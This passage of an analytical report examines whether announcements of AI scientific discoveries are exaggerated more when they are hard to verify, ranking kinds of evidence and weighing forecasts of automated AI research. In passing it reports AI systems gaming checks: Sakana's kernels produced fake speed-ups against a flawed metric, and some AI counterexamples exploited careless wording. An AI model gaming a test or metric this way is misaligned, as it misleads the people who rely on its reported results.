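| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Read the papers it found | Low: minutes | Novelty | Severe | About a day |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct | Run proof checkers | Low: minutes on a rented computer | None | – | – |
| Sakana's kernels run 10 to 100 times faster | Rerun and time them | Low: hours | Truth | Severe | About a day |
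| Rentosertib's trials were world firsts | Compare trial dates | Low: minutes | Novelty | Moderate | Contrary dates already public |
| The AI co-scientist solved a ten-year mystery in two days | Read the team's 2023 paper | Low: hours | AI's share | Moderate | Weeks |
| OpenAI proved that Yang–Mills theory exists | Compare the formal statement with standard definitions | Medium: a month for five experts | Truth | Mild | A month |
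| The Yang–Mills proof credits earlier work properly | Compare it with the literature | Medium: weeks | Novelty | Moderate | A month |
| Claude's proteins bind their targets | Blinded tests at two laboratories | Medium: weeks | None | – | – |
| Claude designs binders as well as leading experts | Matched contest | Medium: weeks, and $10,000 of computing per target | Truth | Moderate | Open |
| The A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets | Refit the X-ray patterns | Medium: weeks | Truth | Mild | 26 months |
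| The A-Lab's compounds were new | Search the literature | Medium: weeks | Novelty | Severe | 26 months |
| Microbial DNA tells cancers apart | Recount public data | Medium: specialist computing | Truth | Severe | Four years |
| Ripasudil makes eye cells swallow 7.5 times as much | Reanalyse or repeat the test | Medium: weeks | Truth | Moderate | A year |
| Ripasudil is a "novel treatment" for sight loss | Clinical trials | High: years | Importance | Severe | Open |
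| Microbial DNA might lead to a blood test for cancer | Study of new patients | High: years | None | – | – |
| GNoME greatly expanded the known stable materials | Make the crystals | High: centuries for one laboratory | Importance | Moderate | Open |
| Claude discovered ART autonomously | Inspect training records | High: closed | AI's share | Moderate | Open |
| ART resembles CRISPR but has no known function | Laboratory experiments | High: possibly years | None | – | – |
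| Rentosertib could stop or reverse lung scarring | Year-long trial in 320 patients | High: September 2027 at the earliest | Truth | Moderate | Open |
| An AI tool raised a company's output of new materials by 44% | Inspect the company's records | High: closed | Truth | Severe | Six months |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Inspect redacted data | High: closed | None found | – | Open |

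### Frequency, severity and duration

The announcers inflated four of the five low-difficulty claims, seven of the eight medium ones and five of the eight high ones. Each group has two severe cases. In this table, claims that were harder to verify were not inflated more often or more severely.

The comparison of frequencies depends heavily on which claims are in the table. Adding four other Lean-checked results from 2026 (the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the Navier–Stokes flow, Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups) would cut the share of inflated claims in the easiest group from four in five to four in nine, which would make the hypothesis look better.

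Difficulty is more closely related to how long an overstatement lasts. When critics exposed a low-difficulty claim, they did so within weeks. Corrections in the medium group took between a month and four years, and most inflated claims in the high group are still unresolved. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can correct a claim before somebody checks it. But speed also depends on whether anyone has the authority and the motive to force a correction. MIT acted much faster on its student's paper than *Nature* did on the A-Lab's, although outsiders could check only the A-Lab's.

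Comparing claims from the same source is fairer because the announcer and the incentives stay the same. The harder claim was more inflated in three of five such comparisons, a split consistent with chance. Those three were Claude's proteins, Robin's eye drug, and Kosmos, whose interpretations were less accurate than its data analyses. The easier claim was more inflated in the other two. Poore, Knight and colleagues were wrong about the microbes but cautious about a blood test, and the A-Lab team was most wrong about novelty, which a literature search could have tested.

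The Erdős and Sakana episodes are the strongest evidence against the idea that people exaggerate because they expect not to be caught. Haste is a better explanation, since both companies already had everything they needed to find the error. A month after the Erdős posts, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described the same work accurately, as locating published solutions to ten problems "not previously marked as known".

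The uninflated claims in the hardest-to-check group were all hedged. Anthropic admitted that it did not know what ART does, and METR published a range of 1.1 to 2.9 alongside its main estimate. Nobody has confirmed these claims, so they have "held up" only in the sense that their wording matches the evidence. They still show that people can describe hard-to-check results carefully.

### Rival explanations

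**Commercial incentive** fits many of the rows. OpenAI, Sakana, Insilico and Anthropic all sell something that a discovery makes more attractive. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading US newspapers, found that coverage of AI was generally cautious but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. However, the two most serious failures in the table, the tumour microbes and the materials laboratory, came from universities. Commercial incentive also cannot explain why Anthropic hedged about ART's function five weeks after overstating its comparison with human protein designers. A better version would cover every kind of reward, since academics have careers to advance, but it would then apply to nearly everyone and predict little.

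**Press offices** exaggerate even when the research has nothing to do with AI. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them, and then with the resulting news stories. A release counted as exaggerated if it went further than its paper:

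| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice led to coverage 59% of the time and others 52%, a difference that chance could explain. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news recurred for causes and for animal research but not for advice, which may be too hard to define. The paper also cites a Dutch study in which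 exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely as others to make the news, so exaggeration may still increase coverage.

A later follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), is more relevant to verification. It compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after the original study had drawn wide attention. The share that overstated causation fell from 28% to 13%. If the attention caused the fall, people exaggerate less when they know somebody is checking, as the hypothesis implies. But a similar measure gave 19% for 2011, so the 2014 figure may have been unusually high.

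Press offices can explain only some of the AI cases. Anthropic's announcement about protein design went beyond its own technical report, which is the pattern Sumner and colleagues found. But the A-Lab's claim of novelty and Robin's claim of a "novel treatment" were in the scientific papers themselves.

**Low pre-study odds** could make biology look worse than mathematics even if everyone were equally honest, because most ideas about disease are wrong. But the odds in mathematics have also been low. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) estimated AI's true success rate on open Erdős problems at one or two percent. Suppose that 1.5% of attempted proofs are correct, and that a check accepts 80% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Only about 20% of the accepted proofs would be correct. If Lean did the checking instead, nearly all of them would be. Low odds therefore lead to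 the most false claims where checking is weak, so this explanation complements the hypothesis more than it competes with it. It also explains only false results, whereas many of the overstatements in the table concern novelty, importance or the AI's share of the work.

The most serious rival explanation is that AI is better at tasks whose results are easy to check. If *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is right, proofs hold up more often than drug hypotheses because the models are better at producing proofs, regardless of how careful the people announcing the results are. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that AI progresses rapidly on verifiable tasks and lags on many others.

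This rival explanation predicts which results are true, and it fits the mathematics well. It gives no reason to expect honest claims about anything the check leaves out. A computer can verify a theorem, but RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) calls "useful" and even "novel" "unexpectedly fuzzy and subjective". The Erdős claim failed on novelty. Training against a flawed check also produces results that only look good, such as Sakana's kernels.

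Tests on unpublished problems show the same gap between correctness and credit. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten research problems whose proofs nobody had published. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven or more of them. But *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that several solutions credited earlier work so poorly that they would count as plagiarism if a person had submitted them.

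### The selection problem

A table like this one includes only overstatements that somebody has noticed. Suppose companies make 100 claims that are easy to verify and 100 that are hard to verify, and inflate 30 of each. If sceptics check a random 90% of the easy claims and 20% of the hard ones, they will expose, on average, 27 inflated easy claims and six inflated hard ones. Easy claims would appear to be inflated more than four times as often, although the true rates are equal.

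However, sceptics check claims that look suspicious or have become famous, not a random sample. If 15 of the 20 hard claims they check are inflated, a reader who looks only at checked claims will conclude that 75% of hard claims are inflated. The bias can therefore go either way, depending on whether one counts exposed claims or divides that count by the number of checks. This report's cases are biased towards inflated claims, since the A-Lab, the tumour microbes and the MIT paper are well known mainly because they failed.

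Developers also distort the record of AI capability by not reporting failures. Tao observes that people have little reason to report that an AI made no progress on a problem, and that such reports rarely spread. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives a full count for a screening of 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The AI dealt with 13 of them. Five of those solutions seemed new, and eight were already in the literature. The number of new solutions may be four, the figure given in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

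Jenne and colleagues ran OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent papers. The models offered a proof or counterexample for 125, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the same model. No expert checked them. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed, about 60% were standard examples that a specialist would try first. Some, such as one that used the trivial group (which has a single element), exploited careless wording in the conjecture. If a company had announced that its AI had resolved more than half of a random sample of open conjectures, it would have overstated the importance of the result even if every argument were valid.

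Many overstatements go undetected because records are missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They had reported a method for checking novelty for only 38%.

### How well anything predicts replication

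To judge verification difficulty as a warning sign, it helps to know how well other warning signs work. The SCORE programme also asked people and machines to predict which social-science findings would replicate. One group of people held structured discussions of each claim before making estimates, and another traded on a prediction market.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* scores the market and the discussion groups by AUC, the chance that a claim that replicated was rated higher than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and both methods had a median of 0.76. The market classified 73% of claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%. These figures come from only 37 replications, so the market's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 59% to 87%. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings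 on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 78% and 76%, because it uses each method's best-performing measure. Zimmer (2026) reports that experts were correct about three quarters of the time across 132 replications.

The AI systems did much worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that judgements from three systems had roughly the same spread as human judgements but did not predict which claims would replicate.

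The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, then ran a public contest for newer systems. The contest used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of replication and *o* is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth | Replication rate of bottom-rated fifth |
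|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points above bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The later systems had clearly found some signal, but they did worse in the third round, when the Center for Open Science switched from SCORE's claims to health behaviour research. This suggests that part of what they had learned did not carry over to a new field. The Center wants scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such predictions.

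Hundreds of people who read the claims closely were right about three-quarters of the time. Verification difficulty is a single, cruder feature, so it would be surprising if it did better alone. SCORE also found that different measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, which is a reason to doubt any single shortcut. These results do not test the hypothesis directly, because replication does not measure inflation.

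### A study that would test the hypothesis

A proper test would begin with a list of claims chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could collect every announcement of an AI discovery in a fixed period from company blogs, university press offices and preprint servers, then sample at random within each field. Mathematics already has a partial list. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) went through all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026. They found 717 records of work on named open problems in papers where AI had made a substantive contribution. The papers' authors described 510 of the problems as fully resolved, and nobody has checked those descriptions as a group.

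Researchers would split each announcement into four assertions, about its truth, its novelty, the AI's share of the work and its importance. One panel would rate how hard each assertion is to check, based on cost, delay, noise, disagreement over success, and access. This panel would finish before anyone knew the outcomes and would not see who had made the claim. A second panel, unaware of the first panel's ratings, would judge how far the wording went beyond the evidence available at the time of the announcement.

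Sumner and colleagues showed that the second step is practical. Their coders took three to four hours for each paper with its press release and news stories, and agreed 91% of the time. Software might reduce the work, since *RIGOURATE* (2026) presents a method for scoring how far a machine-learning paper's claims exceed its evidence. Judging novelty would be harder, since Ding and colleagues' coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about whether a developer had released code.

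If 30% of easy-to-verify claims and 45% of hard-to-verify claims are inflated, the study would need about 160 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two coders each spending three and a half hours on every claim, coding would take roughly 2,200 hours. Claims from the same announcement resemble one another, so the number of claims needed would be somewhat higher. The main analysis would compare claims within announcements, which holds the announcer's incentives constant. A second analysis would compare announcements, adjusting for field, commercial stake and whether a press office was involved.

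Determining whether verification difficulty or AI's uneven abilities better explains the inflation would also require records of failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a useful model. Its developers chose 68 open problems in advance, allowed $300 for each and formally verified every solution, so failed attempts counted too.

The panels would still miss some of the worst cases. The MIT paper's wording matched the data it reported, but nobody could trust the data. The researchers would therefore have to fund decisive checks on a random subset of claims, including those that nobody doubted, and follow every claim for the same length of time, perhaps three years. They would record claims still unsettled at that point as unsettled instead of dropping them. The researchers could then tell whether people exaggerate more when checking is hard, or exaggerate about equally everywhere and take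 longer to be found out when checking is hard.

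## Which domains give trustworthy evidence for forecasting automated research

Nobody has run such a study yet, so a forecaster who reads about a new AI discovery has to judge how likely the report is to be true and how closely the AI's task resembles the research the forecaster wants to predict.

### Updating on one report, and on several

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a developer then reports a positive result. In Ioannidis's model, with power of 0.8 and α of 0.05, the report multiplies the odds by 8.3 if the bias is 0.05, which raises the probability to about 89%. If the bias is 0.5, the report multiplies the odds by only 1.7, which raises the probability to 63%. A forecaster can only estimate the bias of an announcement, by asking who chose the task, who scored it, and whether anyone would have heard about a failure.

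In the model, bias turns negatives into positives but never the reverse, so a report of failure is equally informative whatever the bias. It multiplies the odds by (1 − power)/(1 − α) = 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21, which cuts the probability from 50% to 17%. A company's admission that its AI failed is therefore stronger evidence than its announcement of a success, but companies seldom publish such admissions.

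Several reports that share a bias provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose five reports all support the claim, each with a bias of 0.5. If the bias affected each report independently, the forecaster could multiply the odds by about 1.7 five times, for a combined multiplier of 14.8, and the probability would reach 94%.

Suppose all five teams used the same scoring program, and that program has a 50% chance of containing a bug that makes every result positive. Without the bug, five tests of a true claim would all succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, while five tests of a false claim almost never would. The chance of five positive reports is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.66 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. The multiplier is 1.3, and the probability is 57%, which is lower than after a single report. Tests with a power of 0.8 would probably have missed a true effect at least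 once, so five successes are partly evidence of the bug. Even if the tests never missed a true effect, the multiplier could not exceed 2.

More than a dozen studies reused the same faulty tumour microbiome data, so a forecaster who treated them as independent evidence would have counted the same error repeatedly. One company's announcements can also share a bias, because the same people decide which results to publish. It is safer to group reports that could all be wrong for the same reason, and to give each group about the weight of one report.

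### Six kinds of evidence, ranked

The list below ranks domains by how much an outsider can trust the stated result. It does not yet account for whether the task resembles the rest of research.

| Rank | Evidence | Who chooses the tasks | Who or what judges the results | Do failures count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine-checked proofs | Usually the developer | A proof checker | Rarely |
| 2 | Unpublished problems with known answers | Outside experts | An answer key | Yes |
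| 3 | Blind contests | The organisers | Independent assessors or laboratories | Yes |
| 4 | Assays by outside laboratories | Usually the developer | A hired laboratory | Only for the samples sent |
| 5 | Controlled trials of productivity | Researchers and participants | Measured working time | Yes |
| 6 | Case studies chosen by the developer | The developer | Usually the developer | No |

Machine-checked proofs rank first because bias is close to zero once a specialist has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. Readers have to separate them from weaker results announced at the same time. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis alongside "a candidate framework for quantizing gravity" and a proposed definition of the Standard Model of particle physics. The proof justifies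 a large update to forecasts, while the other two results so far justify only a small one. A single proof also doesn't show how often attempts succeed, so the second and third kinds of evidence are better for estimating a success rate.

### Unpublished problems in physics

The best recent example of the second kind is from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems related to current research that had a known, hard-to-guess answer and no published solution, and received 50. An expert working without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, though a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would need much longer.

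Many physics answers are formulas with many equivalent forms, so the team added numerical values to the questions. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version specified the particle's mass and speed and the properties of the material, so the agent had to return two numbers that a program could compare with the answer key.

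The team tested each agent once with web search and once without it:

| Agent's model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without it (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 problems correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 each. With web search, it failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would generate a given curve and which no agent solved. Most scores barely changed without web search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

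The team at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and none in the model's. Rechecking answers where a model and the key disagree can only raise the model's score, so this procedure might slightly inflate it. The effect is probably small, because a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as an expert by chance.

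Two other weaknesses matter more. Some experts had used AI tools to work out their answers, so the team cannot rule out data leakage. With 50 problems and one run, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's true success rate runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. Neither weakness casts much doubt on the best agents' ability to do this kind of calculation, but they might still reach a right number through invalid reasoning. According to *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

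### Blind contests

In a blind contest, organisers set everyone the same task and keep the answer secret until all entries are in. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has done this for protein structures every two years since 1994. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have measured but not yet released. The organisers publish only the amino-acid sequences, competitors predict the shapes, and independent assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them.

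Biologists could trust AlphaFold2's breakthrough at the fourteenth CASP contest because Google DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, could not have trained on the answers, and competed against other groups on the same targets. By 2024 the contest had expanded from single proteins to RNA, DNA and large complexes, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*.

CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, applies the idea to an early step in drug discovery, finding small molecules that bind to a protein. *CACHE Challenge #3* (2026) describes a contest over a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Applicants first score one another's proposed methods without knowing whose they are. The top 25 applicants then have three months to choose 100 molecules each from a commercial catalogue, and the organisers buy the molecules and have them tested. Teams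 with a promising molecule can choose up to 50 similar ones for a second round. If several related molecules bind, the first result was probably not a fluke. The second round also gives a good method another chance if its first picks narrowly missed, so CACHE presents the two rounds as a guard against both false positives and false negatives.

In an earlier challenge against a different protein from the same virus, 23 teams chose 1,957 molecules, of which only 0.7% (about 14) bound to the protein, according to Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025). In the third challenge, more than 85% of the 1,739 molecules were chemically new, but the best confirmed ones resembled molecules that other researchers had already published.

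Developers' own reports can show much higher success rates. *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*, a review, found that developers had evaluated most methods only by computer. Among the exceptions was the program SMILES-RNN, for which eight of nine molecules made in the laboratory bound to their target. The gap between eight in nine and 0.7% doesn't measure exaggeration, because the CACHE target was hard and the two tests counted different things. But a reader who saw only the published successes would badly overestimate how often such methods work on a new target.

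Contests also have limits. The targets change each round, so a higher hit rate might only mean an easier protein. In the fifth challenge, for example, the organisers gave competitors large datasets of molecules already known to bind the target, according to Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR*. AI companies also replace their best models every few months, so a contest held every two years will miss most of them.

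### Assays, trials and case studies

Outside laboratories rank fourth because, although they measure results independently, the developer usually picks the targets, sends the samples and decides how to count the results. The hit rate for Anthropic's protein binders was trustworthy, but the comparison with leading experts wasn't, because no laboratory had tested it.

Controlled trials of productivity rank fifth, although they measure how much more people get done with AI, which is closest to what a forecaster wants to know. They rank low because, as METR found, the margins of error are wide and many developers no longer want to work without AI.

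Case studies chosen by the developer rank last because readers see only the successes. They also often measure output instead of value. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. These figures show that AI can produce papers cheaply and quickly, but they don't measure how many of the 100 contained a true and useful finding. Kong and colleagues also report that AI-generated ideas often look worse once somebody has tried them.

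### Why the best evidence may mislead

The main objection to relying on this ranking concerns how developers train AI. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers call scores assigned by a program verifiable rewards. With such a program they can run millions of attempts, far more than if an expert had to judge each one.

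Jason Wei, the AI researcher who proposed verifier's law, predicted in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, where a computer can instantly check whether a solution fits and which of two solutions is better.

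If the law is right, a forecaster who trusts only machine-checked proofs and exact answers sees AI's strongest subjects and might expect the same performance everywhere. Benchmark designers add to this bias. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, selected because their solutions allow comparatively clear checks. That is sensible for a test, but it leaves out the problems on which AI may be weakest.

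Chandra and colleagues raise the same concern about their own benchmark. A physicist first needs a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation. Only the last step produces the kind of problem they collected. In their experience, agents that propose new problems dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They also advised contributors to publish important results instead of donating them, so the benchmark contains no major open problem.

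Suppose an AI picks a worthwhile question 20% of the time and gets the calculation right 98% of the time. About 19.6% of its projects would then succeed, and perfect calculation would raise that only to 20%. Further progress on the benchmark would therefore hardly change the AI's value as an independent physicist.

The objection is serious but has limits. Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. He also observes that benchmarks without objective, fast and reliable checks would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore measured much less of AI's progress on hard-to-verify tasks, and some of the apparent gap between the two kinds of task may come from missing data. People can also make a task easier to check through work done beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, as the physicists did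 when they turned formulas into numbers. Finally, skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. Whether they do is the central question in the dispute over what mathematics implies for AI research.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained why he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects the resulting acceleration to produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said such "superintelligence" was at least most of a decade away.

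Patel argues from the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He accepts that this progress favours easily checked work such as finding counterexamples. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

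Patel then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and they value most conjectures for the theories that a proof might inspire. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use it without understanding why it works. An AI that patiently tried thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be of limited use to mathematicians but very valuable to an AI company. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have been invented two years earlier.

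Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up the work. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" over 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures are weak evidence by the ranking above because both companies measured themselves. The OpenAI figure also measures how much AI the researchers used rather than what they achieved with it.

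Cindy Wu objected on social media that improving a metric first requires someone to define it, and that turning vague goals into scores that AI cannot game is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good metrics already exist, the main one being held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Others could include how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that real advances tend to show up on many metrics at once. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images.

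The reply is strong for held-out loss, which is easy to measure and hard to fake if the test text stays secret. It is weaker for everything developers want beyond good prediction. They cannot tell from a lower loss whether a model will cheat on a task or be useful to scientists. The fake speed-ups of Sakana's kernels also came from a metric that had looked objective.

### Erdil's longer timeline

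Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts a different step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 27, 2026), he said the main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power stays fixed and the only new data is what AI generates. Better AIs find more efficient ways to use those resources, which produces still better AIs, and the loop continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months.

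Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to make this likely, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He is not generally pessimistic about AI, since he expects that by 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His timelines also seem to have shortened. Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

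The proofs of 2026 are much more relevant to Patel's argument than to Erdil's doubt. They are good evidence that AI can search persistently through well-defined problems. But checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a new training method may require training a large model. If an AI company has a thousand promising ideas but only enough computers to test ten, its progress is limited by computing power. Better ideas would help, as would tests that needed less computing power, but nothing in mathematics shows how much progress they would allow before the shortage of computers stopped it.

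Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes a position between the two in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run models across many chips. He expects this to make experiments far easier and good ideas more valuable, but he doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature.

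### What follows for AI research and biomedicine

AI research includes both tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that are very hard to verify, so a single forecast for "automated AI research" is too coarse. A developer can check in seconds whether a piece of code runs faster. Finding out whether a new training method still works in a much larger model may take weeks and a great deal of money. Researchers can disagree for years about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Even mathematicians face this last problem. Patel's 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, includes a section on how confirming the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

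Evidence from proofs and coding tests therefore justifies a large update to forecasts of automated engineering, a moderate one for the search for better training methods, and a small one for choosing what to study. This matches the survey by Kong and colleagues, who found AI strongest on structured tasks that outsiders can check and much weaker on work that needs novelty or scientific judgement. Their survey ends in June 2026, before several of the year's biggest results, so the gap may have narrowed since.

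Where no automatic check exists, expert attention limits progress. Nie and colleagues give a formula for how many AI results experts must review to find one valid result. If a share *p* of the results are valid, and a filter rejects a share *r* of the invalid ones and a share *f* of the valid ones, the number is:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*[1 − *f*])

With the error rates of their best filter on research-level problems (*r* = 0.62 and *f* = 0.05), experts would have to do about 41 reviews for each valid result if only 1% of results were valid, but fewer than three if 20% were. A fairly modest improvement in the AI could therefore make a whole field suddenly productive, and a forecaster who tracked only the number of confirmed discoveries would get little warning.

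Progress in biomedicine is harder to forecast from progress in mathematics because experts cannot settle most biomedical claims by reading. During one 52-week drug trial, a program that checks one candidate a minute can check more than 500,000. AI systems in biomedicine will therefore have to learn from far fewer results, many of them noisy, as Fang and colleagues point out.

Blind contests give forecasters solid evidence about early steps, such as predicting a protein's shape or finding a molecule that binds, but they do not test whether the molecule helps a patient. Success in mathematics should therefore raise expectations for the parts of biomedicine done on a computer, but raise them much less for the complete path to a treatment. Large trials are also slow enough that no drug designed by a model from late 2026 could have finished one yet, so sceptics cannot treat the lack of such a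 drug as evidence that these models design bad drugs.

### Combining trust and representativeness

A forecaster can combine the two judgements with a little probability. Let *C* be the claim that a report supports, and *F* the event to forecast. If the report matters to *F* only because it makes *C* more or less likely, then:

change in P(*F*) = [P(*C*) after the report − P(*C*) before] × [P(*F*) if *C* is true − P(*F*) if *C* is false]

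The first bracket depends on how trustworthy the report is. The second depends on how representative the task is, since success on a very different task would hardly change the forecast. Because the rule multiplies the two, a report should have little effect if it is untrustworthy or its task is unrepresentative.

Take the forecast that by the end of 2028 an AI system will run AI research projects, from choosing the question to the final result, as well as an experienced researcher does, in the opinion of experts who don't know which projects were the AI's. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% and considers three pieces of evidence separately. The probabilities are illustrative:

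| Evidence | Claim (*C*) | P(*C*) before and after | P(*F*) if *C* is true or false | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof of a famous conjecture | AI can solve famous, well-defined problems | 50%, then nearly 100% | 35% or 25% | 35% |
| Developer's case study, bias 0.5 | AI can now run some whole projects well | 50%, then 63% | 50% or 10% | 35% |
| Independent blind test, bias 0.05 | AI can now run some whole projects well | 50%, then 89% | 50% or 10% | 46% |

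The proof and the case study each move the forecast by about five percentage points. The proof is almost certainly correct, but it concerns a different kind of work from the research being forecast. The case study does examine that kind of research, but its findings are hard to believe. An independent blind test of whole projects would move the forecast about three times as far as either.

The rule also limits how much a forecaster can learn from repeated successes. Once the forecaster is almost certain that AI can solve famous, well-defined problems, the first bracket is close to zero for the next such proof, no matter how well known the conjecture is.

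Someone persuaded by Patel's comparison between mathematics and AI research would put a larger number in the second bracket. If P(*F*) were 45% with *C* true and 15% with *C* false, the same proof would raise the forecast from 30% to 45%. Erdil's doubt about the software-only singularity concerns a separate forecast of how fast AI would improve once it could do the research. Evidence on that would require giving AI research teams a fixed amount of computing power and measuring whether their progress sped up or slowed.
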